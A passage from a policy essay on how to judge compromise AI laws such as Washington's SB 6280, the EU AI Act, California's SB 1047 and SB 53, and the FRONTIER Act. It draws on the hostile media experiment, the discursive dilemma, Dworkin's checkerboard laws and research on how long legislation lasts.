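One reason compromise rules draw criticism is that the bargaining rarely ends when a law passes. On the day Washington's governor signed SB 6280, the ACLU of Washington (2020) promised to "continue to push for a moratorium". A group that had praised the law would have found it harder to ask for a stricter one. Complaints are even more useful before a text is final. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Lori Trahan called the Great American AI Act "an opening bid, not a final answer" and asked critics to tell her where its wording failed.

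Groups also answer to donors and members. A civil-liberties group that welcomed conditions on police facial recognition might lose supporters who want a ban, and a trade association that called a new duty reasonable might struggle to justify its dues. Quick, strongly worded criticism reassures donors and members. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* came out on the same day as the draft and called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Its objection to preemption may still be right, since anyone could read that clause in a few minutes, but a statement issued that quickly is weak evidence about the rest of the draft.

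Finally, critics usually compare a law with their ideal rather than with what would happen if it failed to pass, so they can sincerely object to parts of a law while accepting it as the best available compromise. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act*, a negotiator for the European Conservatives and Reformists, a right-wing group in the European Parliament, called the agreed text "the only compromise that could be reached" but said the group did not agree with everything in it.

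Some complaints would apply to almost any law. In *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, Meyer (2023) collected reactions to the December 2023 political deal. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies, said legislators should have "hit pause on any legislation" until they understood AI better. He would presumably have said the same about a stricter or looser act, so his objection doesn't show whether this one was too strict.

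A collection of complaints also leaves out people who are content with a law, and they have less reason to issue a statement. Meyer did quote one satisfied group, an association of European AI entrepreneurs whose vice president thought the provisions for smaller companies would strengthen start-ups. Reactions can also change once negotiations end. After the European Parliament's final vote in March 2024, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that industry was welcoming the rules while civil-society groups were more critical. IAPP may have heard from different companies than Meyer did. Or companies may have complained in December because officials still had to write much of the legal text and complaints could influence it, while in March they had more to gain from good relations with the regulator.

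### The hostile media experiment

These reasons suggest that complaints are often tactical. But psychologists have found that people who care strongly about an issue make opposite complaints about the same material even when they have nothing to gain. The classic study, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), concerned American television news about a massacre in Beirut in September 1982. Lebanese Christian militiamen had killed civilians in two refugee camps after Israeli forces moved into the western part of the city, and much of the coverage was about how far Israel was responsible.

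The researchers recruited 144 students at Stanford University, some of them through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. In a questionnaire, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. They all watched the same 36 minutes of news, made up of six segments, mostly in small groups that mixed the three camps, and then rated the coverage.

| Question | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
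|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 (strongly biased against) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each camp thought the coverage favoured the other. Vallone and colleagues found two causes. One is that people judge by different standards. Someone who believes the truth is nearly all on one side will consider a balanced report unfair, even if they describe its content accurately. The other is that people notice or remember different things. The two camps gave very different accounts of how many favourable references to Israel the programmes contained. When the researchers adjusted statistically for these accounts,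 the camps still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair, so both causes seem to have contributed.

In both camps, students who rated themselves as better informed saw the coverage as more hostile to their side. They also tended to be more emotionally involved, so the effects of knowledge and emotion are hard to separate.

Not everyone shows the effect. In a telephone survey of 160 registered voters before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers found that 66 percent thought the media had been fair. Of those who did see bias, 89 percent thought it was against their own candidate. In later trials with supporters of the two main candidates, few of whom had strong feelings about either, the researchers found no general tendency to see hostile bias. *The Hostile Media Effect*, Krismer's statistical review of 35 years of research, nevertheless describes the effect as robust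 across many settings. In a survey experiment with 1,332 Americans, Kaufhold (2024) found a more limited version, in which partisans saw content from the other side as hostile but not the news outlets themselves.

The neutral students' answers are also a problem for the adage, because their average of 3.8 was on the anti-Israeli side of 5, the scale's point for fair coverage. This does not prove that the coverage was biased, because the better-informed neutral students gave ratings about midway between the two camps, and Vallone and colleagues had no objective measure of fairness. The complaints from both camps could not settle the question either, because both would probably have complained about coverage that leaned slightly in either direction.

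### How far the experiment applies to laws

Vallone and colleagues suggested that referees, marriage counsellors and labour arbitrators would face similar accusations of bias. A legislator who brokers a deal between industry and safety advocates is in a similar position. The people who comment on AI bills are well informed and deeply involved, like the students who saw the most bias.

The difference in standards should readily apply to laws too. A group that considers police facial recognition unacceptable on any terms will object to a law that sets careful conditions for it, just as the students objected to reports that gave the other side some credit. Differences in perception may also play a part. Microsoft read SB 6280's clause on human review of important decisions as a check on agencies, while the ACLU read it as a licence for them.

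But the experiment should be applied to laws with caution, because the students watched a broadcast once and answered from memory, while lobbyists employ lawyers who can reread a bill clause by clause. The students also judged whether a report was fair, whereas a law imposes real costs and leaves gaps. When a company says that an audit will be expensive, or a civil-liberties group says that a law lets police search recorded footage without a warrant, the claim may be true. The experiment is therefore a good reason to expect complaints from both sides whatever a law contains, but it doesn't justify dismissing any particular complaint.

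### The fallacy of the middle

Criticism from both sides does not prove that a law is balanced. People who think it does often assume that the best rule lies between the two sides' demands, an error philosophers call the middle-ground fallacy. The midpoint depends on what each side chooses to demand, and neither side has to demand the rule it considers best.

Suppose strictness is scored from 0 to 10. If industry asks for 2 and safety advocates ask for 8, the midpoint is 5. If the advocates ask for 10 instead, the midpoint rises to 6, although nothing about the technology has changed. Industry can bring it back to 5 by asking for 0. If both sides know that legislators will split the difference, both have a reason to exaggerate, and the side that exaggerates more does better.

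A compromise can depend heavily on the opening demands. The EU's compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, for example, was reportedly midway, in factors of ten, between Parliament's 10<sup>24</sup> and the Commission's 10<sup>26</sup>. If Parliament had opened with 10<sup>23</sup> and the negotiators had split the difference in the same way, the threshold would have been about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The law would then have presumed that a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations was risky and required its developer to test it for dangers, even though the model would have been no more dangerous.

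Even with fixed demands, the midpoint depends on how it is calculated. The ordinary average of 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> is about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, five times the negotiators' figure of 10<sup>25</sup>, which is the midpoint when counting in factors of ten. Counting that way is natural for computing power, but it is not based on how danger grows with computation.

Splitting the difference can still be a sensible way to end a dispute. It gives each side something and may be the only way to get enough votes. When both sides have made honest demands and neither has better evidence, the middle may also be a reasonable guess. But the agreement itself is not evidence about the facts. Tests can show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the answer need not lie between what its developer and its critics believe.

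### Sorting complaints by their content

The clauses each side objects to, and the changes it wants, are much more informative about a law than the fact that both sides criticize it.

Opposite complaints about a clause suggest that it takes a middle position, but only relative to the groups complaining. Washington's reporting rules for facial recognition drew such complaints. The ACLU objected that nobody had to approve an agency's report, while the Association of Washington Cities wanted a single annual report in place of several reports and procedures. Both complaints could be correct, because paperwork can be very expensive for a city and still protect nobody. It helps to check whether satisfying one side would hurt the other. Legislators could have partly met both complaints by requiring one annual report and having the local council approve it, though the cities might have disliked the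 approval requirement.

When the two sides object to different clauses, the law is probably a package in which each side accepted terms it disliked to get terms it wanted. In the Washington Examiner's account of the Great American AI Act, NetChoice attacked the audits, while unions and watchdog groups attacked the preemption of state laws. The reactions to the AI Act that Meyer collected also mostly concerned different parts of the law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned that strict obligations would drive companies and talent out of Europe, and EDRi objected to live facial recognition and to exemptions for police and migration authorities. Such complaints do not show whether the trade was good. Some groups may give something up without getting anything back, as the children's groups found with the American draft.

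If both sides make the same complaint about a law, the most likely explanation is a fault in its design, and vagueness is a common one. In May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed on changes to the AI Act that would delay and simplify some of its duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, industry and civil-society organisations both complained that the changes simplified little and left a lot of legal uncertainty. The firm agreed and blamed the Act's "many unspecific wordings". It has no obvious reason to exaggerate the uncertainty in the same direction as civil-society groups, although law firms do earn money from uncertainty.

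A complaint shared by both sides still needs checking against the text, because two groups can dislike the same vague phrase and want opposite replacements. Critics may also call a law unclear because it sounds more polite than calling it too strict. In the American draft, the words "specifically regulating" were a real problem. Bullock points out that no existing preemption law uses this phrase, so courts had no direct precedent for how many state laws it would displace. Trahan told Hendrix that any ambiguity that could displace state consumer-protection or civil-rights law was "a problem I want to fix".

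The earlier invented numbers can be extended to show why the content of criticism helps an observer judge a law. Suppose that, among laws that both sides criticise, the two sides agree that a central clause is unclear in 10 percent of calibrated laws, 50 percent of incoherent ones and 20 percent of lopsided ones. An observer who knows only that both sides criticise a law gives probabilities of 0.375 that it is calibrated, 0.375 that it is incoherent and 0.25 that it is lopsided. After learning that both sides call a central clause unclear, the observer should revise these to about 0.14, 0.68 and 0.18. Incoherence is then five times as likely as calibration, when before the two were equally likely.

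### Looking at what groups do

Actions that cost something are usually better evidence than statements, because a group has less reason to take them for show.

A change in formal position can reveal which clause mattered most. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause. Over the next seven weeks the sponsors narrowed the clause, and the group then endorsed the resulting FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office announced the endorsement in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. The office had good reason to publicize it, but a public move from opposition to support is easy to verify. The move suggests that Public Knowledge's original objection was sincere and that the group would not have opposed every compromise. The bill changed in other ways over the summer, so the narrower preemption clause may not fully explain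 the endorsement.

The money or effort a group puts into fighting a law shows how much it thinks is at stake. In March 2020, after Washington's House added a right to sue over facial recognition, the Association of Washington Cities (2020) urged cities to contact their legislators immediately to have it removed. It had complained more mildly about the number of reports. Leading the Future planned to spend many millions on advertisements against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, according to press reports cited in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. This suggests that its donors took such laws seriously, though the advertisements may also have been meant to warn other legislators.

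A lawsuit costs money too, and the plaintiff has to identify the clause it is challenging and the injury it has suffered, and risk losing. But a court decides whether a law is valid, so even a successful challenge may not show whether the rule was too strict.

Compliance can show that a rule is less burdensome than a trade association claimed. Google, Amazon and Meta all belong to CCIA, whose European arm called the EU's code of practice disproportionate. Google and Amazon signed the whole code and Meta refused, so the complaint seems to have reflected some members' views better than others'. Very easy compliance can also be a sign that a rule is weak, and xAI's cursory safety framework under California's SB 53 seems to be an example.

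Whether a group would let a bill die is the most telling sign of its position. Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 despite disliking its lack of audits, whereas the ACLU preferred no new law to SB 6280. Critics of the Great American AI Act divided in a similar way. Bullock wanted Congress to repair the June draft, but the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix.

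How a group acts towards a law shows how it compares that law with the alternative it expects, but not whether the law is good for the public. Two well-organised sides could both be satisfied with a deal that puts the burden on people who have no lobbyists. Before the vote, a threat to kill a bill may also be a bluff.

The table applies these tests to the main cases.

| Law or bill | Complaints | Behaviour | Most likely reading |
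|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's SB 6280 | Opposite, about the same reports and warrants | ACLU and sheriffs opposed it, Microsoft supported it | A middle position between police and civil-liberties groups, on terms that suited a vendor |
| Massachusetts' facial recognition rules | Opposite, about how freely police may search | Governor threatened a veto and then signed a weaker text; ACLU sought a stricter law afterwards | A middle position that moved towards the police |
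| EU AI Act | Mostly about different clauses | Most large developers signed the code of practice, Meta refused | A package |
| California's SB 1047 | Mainly from industry, often against any state law | Catastrophic-risk groups campaigned for the final bill | Too strict for most of industry, and better than no law for its sponsors |
| California's SB 53 | Opposite, about how much the law demands of companies | Catastrophic-risk groups sponsored it, several trade groups stayed at "oppose unless amended" | A middle position that advocates preferred to no law |
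| Great American AI Act draft | About different clauses, plus unclear preemption | Public Knowledge switched to support after the rewrite | A package with a drafting fault |

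## How to tell a coherent compromise from an incoherent one

An incoherent law is about as likely as a calibrated one to draw complaints from both sides. To tell which kind a law is, an observer has to read the text and check whether its parts can work together. An incoherent law might, for example, require companies to pass a test that nobody has designed, or ban a technology and then exempt nearly everyone who uses it. Compromise can produce laws like these even when each legislator's own views are consistent.

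### How consistent voters can write an inconsistent law

Suppose a legislature's three equal blocs vote on whether the risk from AI models is serious, whether good tests for it exist, and whether the law should require testing. All of them agree that the law should require testing if and only if the risk is serious and good tests exist.

| | The risk is serious | Good tests exist | The law should require testing |
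|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc that wants testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc that doubts the tests | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc that doubts the risk | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's votes are consistent, but the legislature as a whole has accepted both reasons for a duty to test and rejected the duty. A law based on these votes could include findings that the risk is serious and that good tests exist, without requiring anyone to use the tests.

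*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. In one example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. Two judges think the contract was valid and two think the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, but only one thinks both. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote separately on validity and breach and let those results decide the case.

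A majority can even accept every reason for a decision that nobody wants. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they can bear the loss of pay. But each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote to keep the pay rise.

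Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure meeting a few modest conditions can always combine individuals' consistent views on connected questions into a consistent group view. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can overrule the majority on at least one. The legislature in the example could impose testing that two blocs oppose, or delete one of the findings that two blocs believe.

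The same problem can arise over several months. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. This can happen with AI laws because negotiators settle different clauses at different times. The EU's negotiators, for example, agreed on rules for general-purpose models before turning to police use of AI. A final vote on the whole text lets legislators reject a contradictory law, but they may still pass it if they think it is better than no law.

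The example depends on everyone agreeing how the three questions are connected. In practice, a legislator might think the risk is serious and the tests are good but testing costs too much. A law that describes a grave danger but requires little of companies can therefore be coherent.

### Weakness that opponents build in

Legislators may also make a law incoherent on purpose. In a 1989 chapter on American government agencies, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that opponents who cannot stop a new agency try to make it ineffective. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, opponents ask for rights to take part in the agency's decisions, appeal them and delay them. They also want politicians to control appointments and the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. Supporters who need the opponents' votes have to accept some of these demands,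 many of which sound like ordinary good government.

Supporters can weaken an agency too. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) summarises Moe's account, in which coalitions fear losing the next election, so they try to put their agencies beyond the reach of later politicians. They may write detailed rules into the law, which then constrain the agency even when its leaders are sympathetic. Moe's examples include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety at work. Labour groups burdened it with awkward mechanisms to force it to act, while business groups obtained a fragmented structure that made it harder to act.

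Lewis attributes a more favourable explanation for such restrictions to Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. The House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the old one, but each fears that another will later change how the agency applies it. Specific rules and procedures make their promises credible, so they can reach a deal. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which let the Commerce Department raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, fits both explanations. The rule would reassure small developers that a future secretary could not extend the law to them, but it would also limit officials' discretion.

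One useful test is whether someone who fully accepted the law's purpose would still want the restriction. The FRONTIER Act would give a company a prompt hearing after an emergency order against its model. Someone worried about catastrophes could support this, because officials make mistakes and the order would stay in force during the hearing. The procedure in Anthropic's leaked draft is harder to defend this way, because the government would have to win in court before it could stop a model that posed an imminent danger.

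A request to weaken an agency can come from honest doubts about it. Anthropic wanted California to remove the new agency from SB 1047, which is what Moe would expect an opponent to ask for. But Anthropic gave the bill qualified support after the legislature met some of its demands, whereas OpenAI did not offer to support it in return for changes.

### Checkerboard laws

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to compromises that split a matter of principle arbitrarily, which he called "checkerboard" laws. Crowe quotes two of his examples in *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity*. A legislature divided over racial discrimination could forbid it on buses but permit it in restaurants, and one divided over abortion could make it a crime only for women born in even-numbered years.

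Nearly everyone would reject the abortion law, but it is hard to explain why. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) sets out Dworkin's reasoning. The law seems fair in one sense, because it gives both sides a share of control over the result. Each side should also think that it leads to fewer injustices than a complete victory for the other side would. Dworkin concluded that the law must violate a separate value, integrity, which a state has if it acts on a coherent set of principles. A checkerboard law violates integrity because the principle that justifies one half of the law is a reason to reject the other half.

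Crowe and Westmoreland both object to such laws, but for different reasons. Westmoreland thinks ordinary justice is enough to rule them out. If a state could treat some women worse to reduce the total number of injustices, it could also convict an innocent person to prevent several other injustices. Crowe thinks integrity is valuable only as a means. People expect the legal system to serve certain basic principles, and a law that contradicts itself cannot do that.

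AI laws contain many arbitrary lines, but most of them are not checkerboards. The exact number in the EU's compute threshold is arbitrary, but models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so the threshold has some connection to the danger. A checkerboard law draws its line using something irrelevant, such as a woman's year of birth to decide whether she may have an abortion. An AI law would be a checkerboard if it required tests only from companies whose names begin with the letters A to M.

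The EU's ban on emotion recognition, which covers employers and schools but not the police, is closer to an incoherent compromise. If the objection is that the software is intrusive and unreliable, it applies at least as strongly to a police interview, where a mistake could put someone in jail. A defender of the exemption could reply that the police protect the public from crime and schools do not. That difference is relevant, unlike an arbitrary one such as birth year, but it justifies the exemption only if the software works well enough to help the police.

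### Agreement without shared reasons

Dworkin might seem to ask too much of legislators, who often agree on a rule but not on the principle behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) gives the example of people who want to protect endangered species. Some believe that humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that obscure species will provide new medicines, but they can all support the same law. People can likewise accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour without a theory of criminal punishment.

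In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein advises people who disagree about an abstraction to look for agreement on something more particular. California's SB 53 is a good example. Anthropic and the catastrophic-risk groups supported it for different reasons. They did not need to agree on how dangerous the models were, because anyone can check whether a company has published a safety plan.

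Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and then go on working together. Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* to encourage cooperation between researchers who study current harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study the dangers of much more capable future systems. They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups could support limits on military AI or measures against AI-generated disinformation.

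An agreement between industry and safety advocates is harder to reach because their interests differ as well as their reasons. A company that accepts the case for audits still has to pay for them. But Sunstein's idea can apply if both sides prefer the deal to what would happen without one.

The three blocs show how an agreement can be coherent without shared reasons. One bloc doubts the tests and another doubts the risk, so both oppose mandatory testing. A law that records only the decision not to require testing is consistent, but it contradicts itself if it also declares that the risk is serious and that good tests exist. Legislators can therefore avoid some incoherence by leaving their reasons out of the text, though this gives officials and courts less guidance on how to interpret it.

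Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle. Suppose researchers develop better tests and convince the bloc that doubted them. That bloc now accepts both reasons for mandatory testing, so two of the three blocs want it. The agreement collapses even though nobody's values have changed. Stix and Maas also regard these agreements as stopgaps. People who settle for one policy too early may end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another.

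Another danger is vagueness. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names particular safety tests with the principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". Nearly anyone could accept the principle, because it leaves open what developers must do. Sunstein notes that Congress has often created regulatory agencies by agreeing that their rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving the details to people who were not part of the agreement. This can work if those people have the authority and time to write the details before companies have to comply, but otherwise the legislators have only postponed their dispute.

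Sunstein's idea therefore answers the charge of incoherence when the shared rule is specific enough to apply without choosing between the parties' reasons. A duty to report an incident within 15 days can be that specific if the law defines an incident clearly. The FRONTIER Act's standard for evaluators is not, because evaluators must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who thinks economic growth can make up for a small chance of mass deaths will apply the standard very differently from one who disagrees.

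### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a law's text.

- **Does each duty have someone able to enforce it?** Opponents can leave a duty in place and take away the means to enforce it. An enforcer needs legal power, information and enough staff.
- **Do the standards it relies on exist?** If they do not, the law should say who will write them and delay the duty until they are ready.
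- **Does the scope match the stated harm?** The line between those the law covers and those it leaves out should have some connection to the harm.
- **Do the exceptions leave the main rule in force?** The rule should still apply in ordinary cases, and people who benefit from an exception should not be the only ones who decide whether it applies.

A law can pass all four tests and still be bad, because they detect incoherence but don't measure whether a law is too strict or too weak. A ban on training any new AI model could pass them, and so could a law that only required developers to register their addresses.

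The verdicts in the table are matters of judgment, and most of them are somewhere between a pass and a failure.

| Law or bill | Someone able to enforce each duty | Standards exist | Scope matches the harm | Main rule survives the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's SB 6280 | Partly: judges decide on warrants, but nobody approves agencies' reports | Mostly: accuracy tests exist | Partly: police can search recorded images without a warrant | Yes: exceptions cover emergencies and missing or dead people |
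| EU AI Act | Mostly: regulators have powers, but providers classify their own systems | Partly: a code exists for general-purpose models, but standards for high-risk systems are incomplete | Mostly: police can still use emotion recognition | Partly: limits on live facial recognition are tight, but national security is exempt |
| California's SB 1047, as amended | Yes: the attorney general can sue, and auditors check companies | Partly: experts had not settled what a good safety protocol contains | Mostly: computation and cost are rough signs of danger | Yes: developers cannot exempt models by judging them safe |
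| California's SB 53 | Partly: the state can seek penalties, but there are no outside audits | Yes: each company writes its own | Partly: most near misses go unreported | Mostly: companies can redact documents but must explain why |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Partly: strong emergency powers, but weak powers to investigate | Partly: the Commerce Department has to write them | Mostly: thresholds can rise but not fall | Yes: all frontier developers must report incidents |

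In Washington State, the rules on warrants are easier to enforce than the rules on reports, because nobody has the power to reject a report. The best argument for the reports is that they serve a political purpose by telling residents and local councils what an agency plans to do. A council that dislikes the plan can refuse to pay for it. This makes the reports more useful than the ACLU suggested, but only where councils are willing to challenge their own police.

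The scope of SB 6280 is harder to defend, because the police can do some of the same harm with recorded footage as with live tracking. The police can act on live tracking at once, which may justify stricter rules for it but does not explain why searches of recorded images need no warrant at all.

The EU's regulators have considerable powers, but the Act set dates for high-risk duties before the technical standards were ready. EU product laws commonly set general requirements and leave standards bodies to work out the technical details. But legislators knew that these standards did not exist and could have delayed the duties until they were ready, so the problem seems to be a fault in the law and not only a failure of administration.

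The national security exemption is a more lasting problem. The government that benefits from the exemption is also the first to decide whether its surveillance qualifies. The strongest defence is that courts can overrule the government, but people can't challenge secret surveillance they don't know about. The exceptions for live facial recognition are much better designed, because the police cannot approve their own use of them.

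California's two bills failed different tests. SB 1047 had strong enforcement, but it would have required outside audits from 2026, when few people had experience auditing frontier models. Supporters could reply that courts have long applied "reasonable care" to new technologies without a technical standard. That argument is good for lawsuits but weaker for audits, because a court can examine what went wrong after an accident, while an auditor has to decide in advance whether precautions are adequate.

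The bill's mark for scope in the table is "mostly" because Newsom's objection about smaller models would lower it, but the state could have updated the definition of a covered model.

SB 53 passes the test on standards because it holds each company to its own framework, which is also why critics consider it weak. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California's approach combines flexibility with "independent accountability". The law is clearly flexible, but without outside audits, officials rely heavily on companies' own documents and on whistleblowers to discover broken promises.

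Defenders can reply that light duties and modest penalties suit a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. This argument is convincing for the safety frameworks, but it makes the narrow rules on incidents look worse, because a law meant to gather evidence should require companies to report near misses.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act handles near misses better, but it doesn't fund the office that would run the system or let that office demand documents after an incident. The very largest developers would have licensed evaluators. For any other developer, the Secretary of Commerce might have to decide whether to suspend a model based largely on what the developer chose to disclose.

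The bill's supporters could reply that a new system cannot have staff or detailed standards before Congress creates it, and that Congress usually funds agencies through separate laws. This is a good answer to the complaints about money and missing standards, as long as companies do not have to comply before the standards are ready. It does not answer the complaint about investigations, because a larger budget would not give officials the legal power to demand documents.

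## What research finds about which laws last

A coherent compromise can still be undone when a new majority takes office or one of the groups that agreed to it asks for changes. Supporters of a deal often argue that it will last because so many groups accepted it. Political scientists have tested versions of this argument, mostly on laws of the US Congress, and their results conflict, partly because they differ on what counts as the end of a law.

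### Measuring durability

Durability is how long a law keeps its original substance before someone repeals, delays, weakens or overrides it. To measure it, a researcher has to choose an event and find its date. Haselswerdt's *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (2014) mentions repeal, amendment, underfunding and expansion as possible fates of a new programme. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* adds court rulings and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

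| Event | What happens | How to date it | Does the law lose its substance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Legislators delete the law | Date of the repeal | Yes |
| Amendment | Legislators change the text | Date of the change | Only if the change weakens the original duties |
| Delay | Legislators postpone the duties | Gap between the old and new deadlines | Yes, until the new deadline |
| Expiry | The law reaches its end date and nobody renews it | End date in the text | Yes, although the original deal included the date |
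| Override | A court or a higher level of government displaces the law | Date of the ruling or the higher law | Yes, for the displaced parts |
| Neglect | Officials lack the money or the will to enforce the law | No single date; budgets and enforcement cases give an indication | Yes, although the text is intact |

Repeals and amendments are the easiest changes to count because they appear in the statute book. But a law can lose its budget without being repealed, and legislators may amend a law to strengthen it.

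A law can also lose its effect while its text and budget stay the same. Galvin and Hacker call this drift and trace it in American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. A fixed fine, such as the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53, is a simple example. If a developer's revenue grows tenfold, the fine falls to a tenth of its former share of that revenue. A study that only counted amendments would miss this change.

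A bad law can last for decades. Congress began to bar Chinese immigrants in 1882 and did not repeal the exclusion acts until the 1940s. A quick amendment does not prove that a law failed, either, since legislators may be correcting a mistake. Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, argue that laws must change with technology and society, but that frequent changes soon after enactment create legal uncertainty.

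### How often laws end

Many of these studies use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, the chance that a law still in force will end in the next year or the next Congress, and tests which conditions raise or lower that chance.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed American federal programmes between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress often ended or restructured programmes, contrary to the common belief that government programmes are immortal. It was most likely to do so when its partisan make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created the programme. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik put their estimate of the risk at 4 to 5 percent a year for a programme's first ten years. At 4 percent, the share of programmes that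 reach their tenth anniversary unchanged is

(1 − 0.04)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.66,

and at 5 percent it is about 0.60. So between a third and two fifths of programmes would end or change form within a decade.

Repeals of major laws are much rarer. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead identify 89 from 1877 to 2012, about one every 18 months. No government publication lists repeals, so they searched old newspapers and reference books. As LegBranch summarises their results, repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned from a long time in the minority. The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 fit this description, and the model estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity roughly tripled the probability of a repeal. For a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade,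 more unity made no difference.

A landmark law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years after enactment and then falls steadily, according to an earlier analysis, LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010).

Two health laws show how poorly support at enactment can predict whether a law lasts. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1988 with large majorities from both parties. It repealed the act a year later after many older people objected to paying for it, as Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* recounts. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* reports that Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against it over six years, but failed to repeal most of it even when they controlled Congress and the White House in 2017.

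### Laws that divided coalitions write

In the best-known study of compromise and durability, *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that laws from diverse coalitions are less durable than laws from strong, unified ones. Laws were more likely to be amended later if they passed under divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress, or if the House and Senate were far apart ideologically when they passed.

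Maltzman and Shipan argue that a unified coalition can entrench the policy it prefers and protect it from later change. Drawing on this research, Brenner and Fazekas add that a unified government can write a more coherent law and give officials more freedom to adapt it, so legislators have less need to amend it. If they are right, some compromises are fragile because they are incoherent, and a well-drafted one could avoid the problem. In a project report on Grantome, Maltzman and Shipan also describe how activist courts use ambiguity in a law to change what legislators agreed to.

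However, Jordan Ragusa's 2010 research on repeals found that laws enacted under divided government last longer than those enacted under unified government, according to Stephenson's *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (2013).

The two results can be reconciled because Maltzman and Shipan studied amendments, while Ragusa studied repeals. A law full of concessions gives every group a clause it would like to revise, but a majority may never want to repeal the whole law. Timing may matter too. Brenner and Fazekas read the American studies as showing that a unified government's laws change less in the first few years and more later. A compromise law could therefore face many early amendments and still be in force decades later.

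A more basic problem with comparing the two kinds of law is that some of the instability researchers attribute to compromise may come from the laws' subjects instead. Legislators bargain hardest over subjects that divide them, and opponents would keep attacking laws on those subjects no matter how they passed.

Whyman (2016), in *The roots of legislative durability*, looked at how legislators reach an agreement as well as who takes part. She recorded how long each of the 268,935 provisions of federal law that Congress passed between 1789 and 2012 lasted, and used logistic and duration analysis (a form of survival analysis) to see which features went with a long life. The most durable provisions had these features in common:

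- Congress debated them at length and did not leave the vote to the last moments of a session.
- Several committees in both chambers usually considered them.
- Congress already had experience of the subject.
- The rules of debate tended to let members propose amendments freely.
- The bill tended to leave out unrelated matters.

Whyman concludes that laws last when legislators seek diverse information, deliberate and reach a substantive compromise. This need not contradict Maltzman and Shipan, because a deal that several committees have examined differs from one that two hostile chambers reach under pressure. But her evidence is correlational, and long debate is only an indirect sign of compromise. Congress may also hurry through laws it expects to need only briefly. For example, Ragusa and Birkhead found that it often repeals war measures soon after the war.

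Several AI compromises lack the features on Whyman's list. The EU's negotiators began discussing the bans on police use at six in the morning after a night of talks, and the Massachusetts Senate attached its frontier-model rules to an economic development package.

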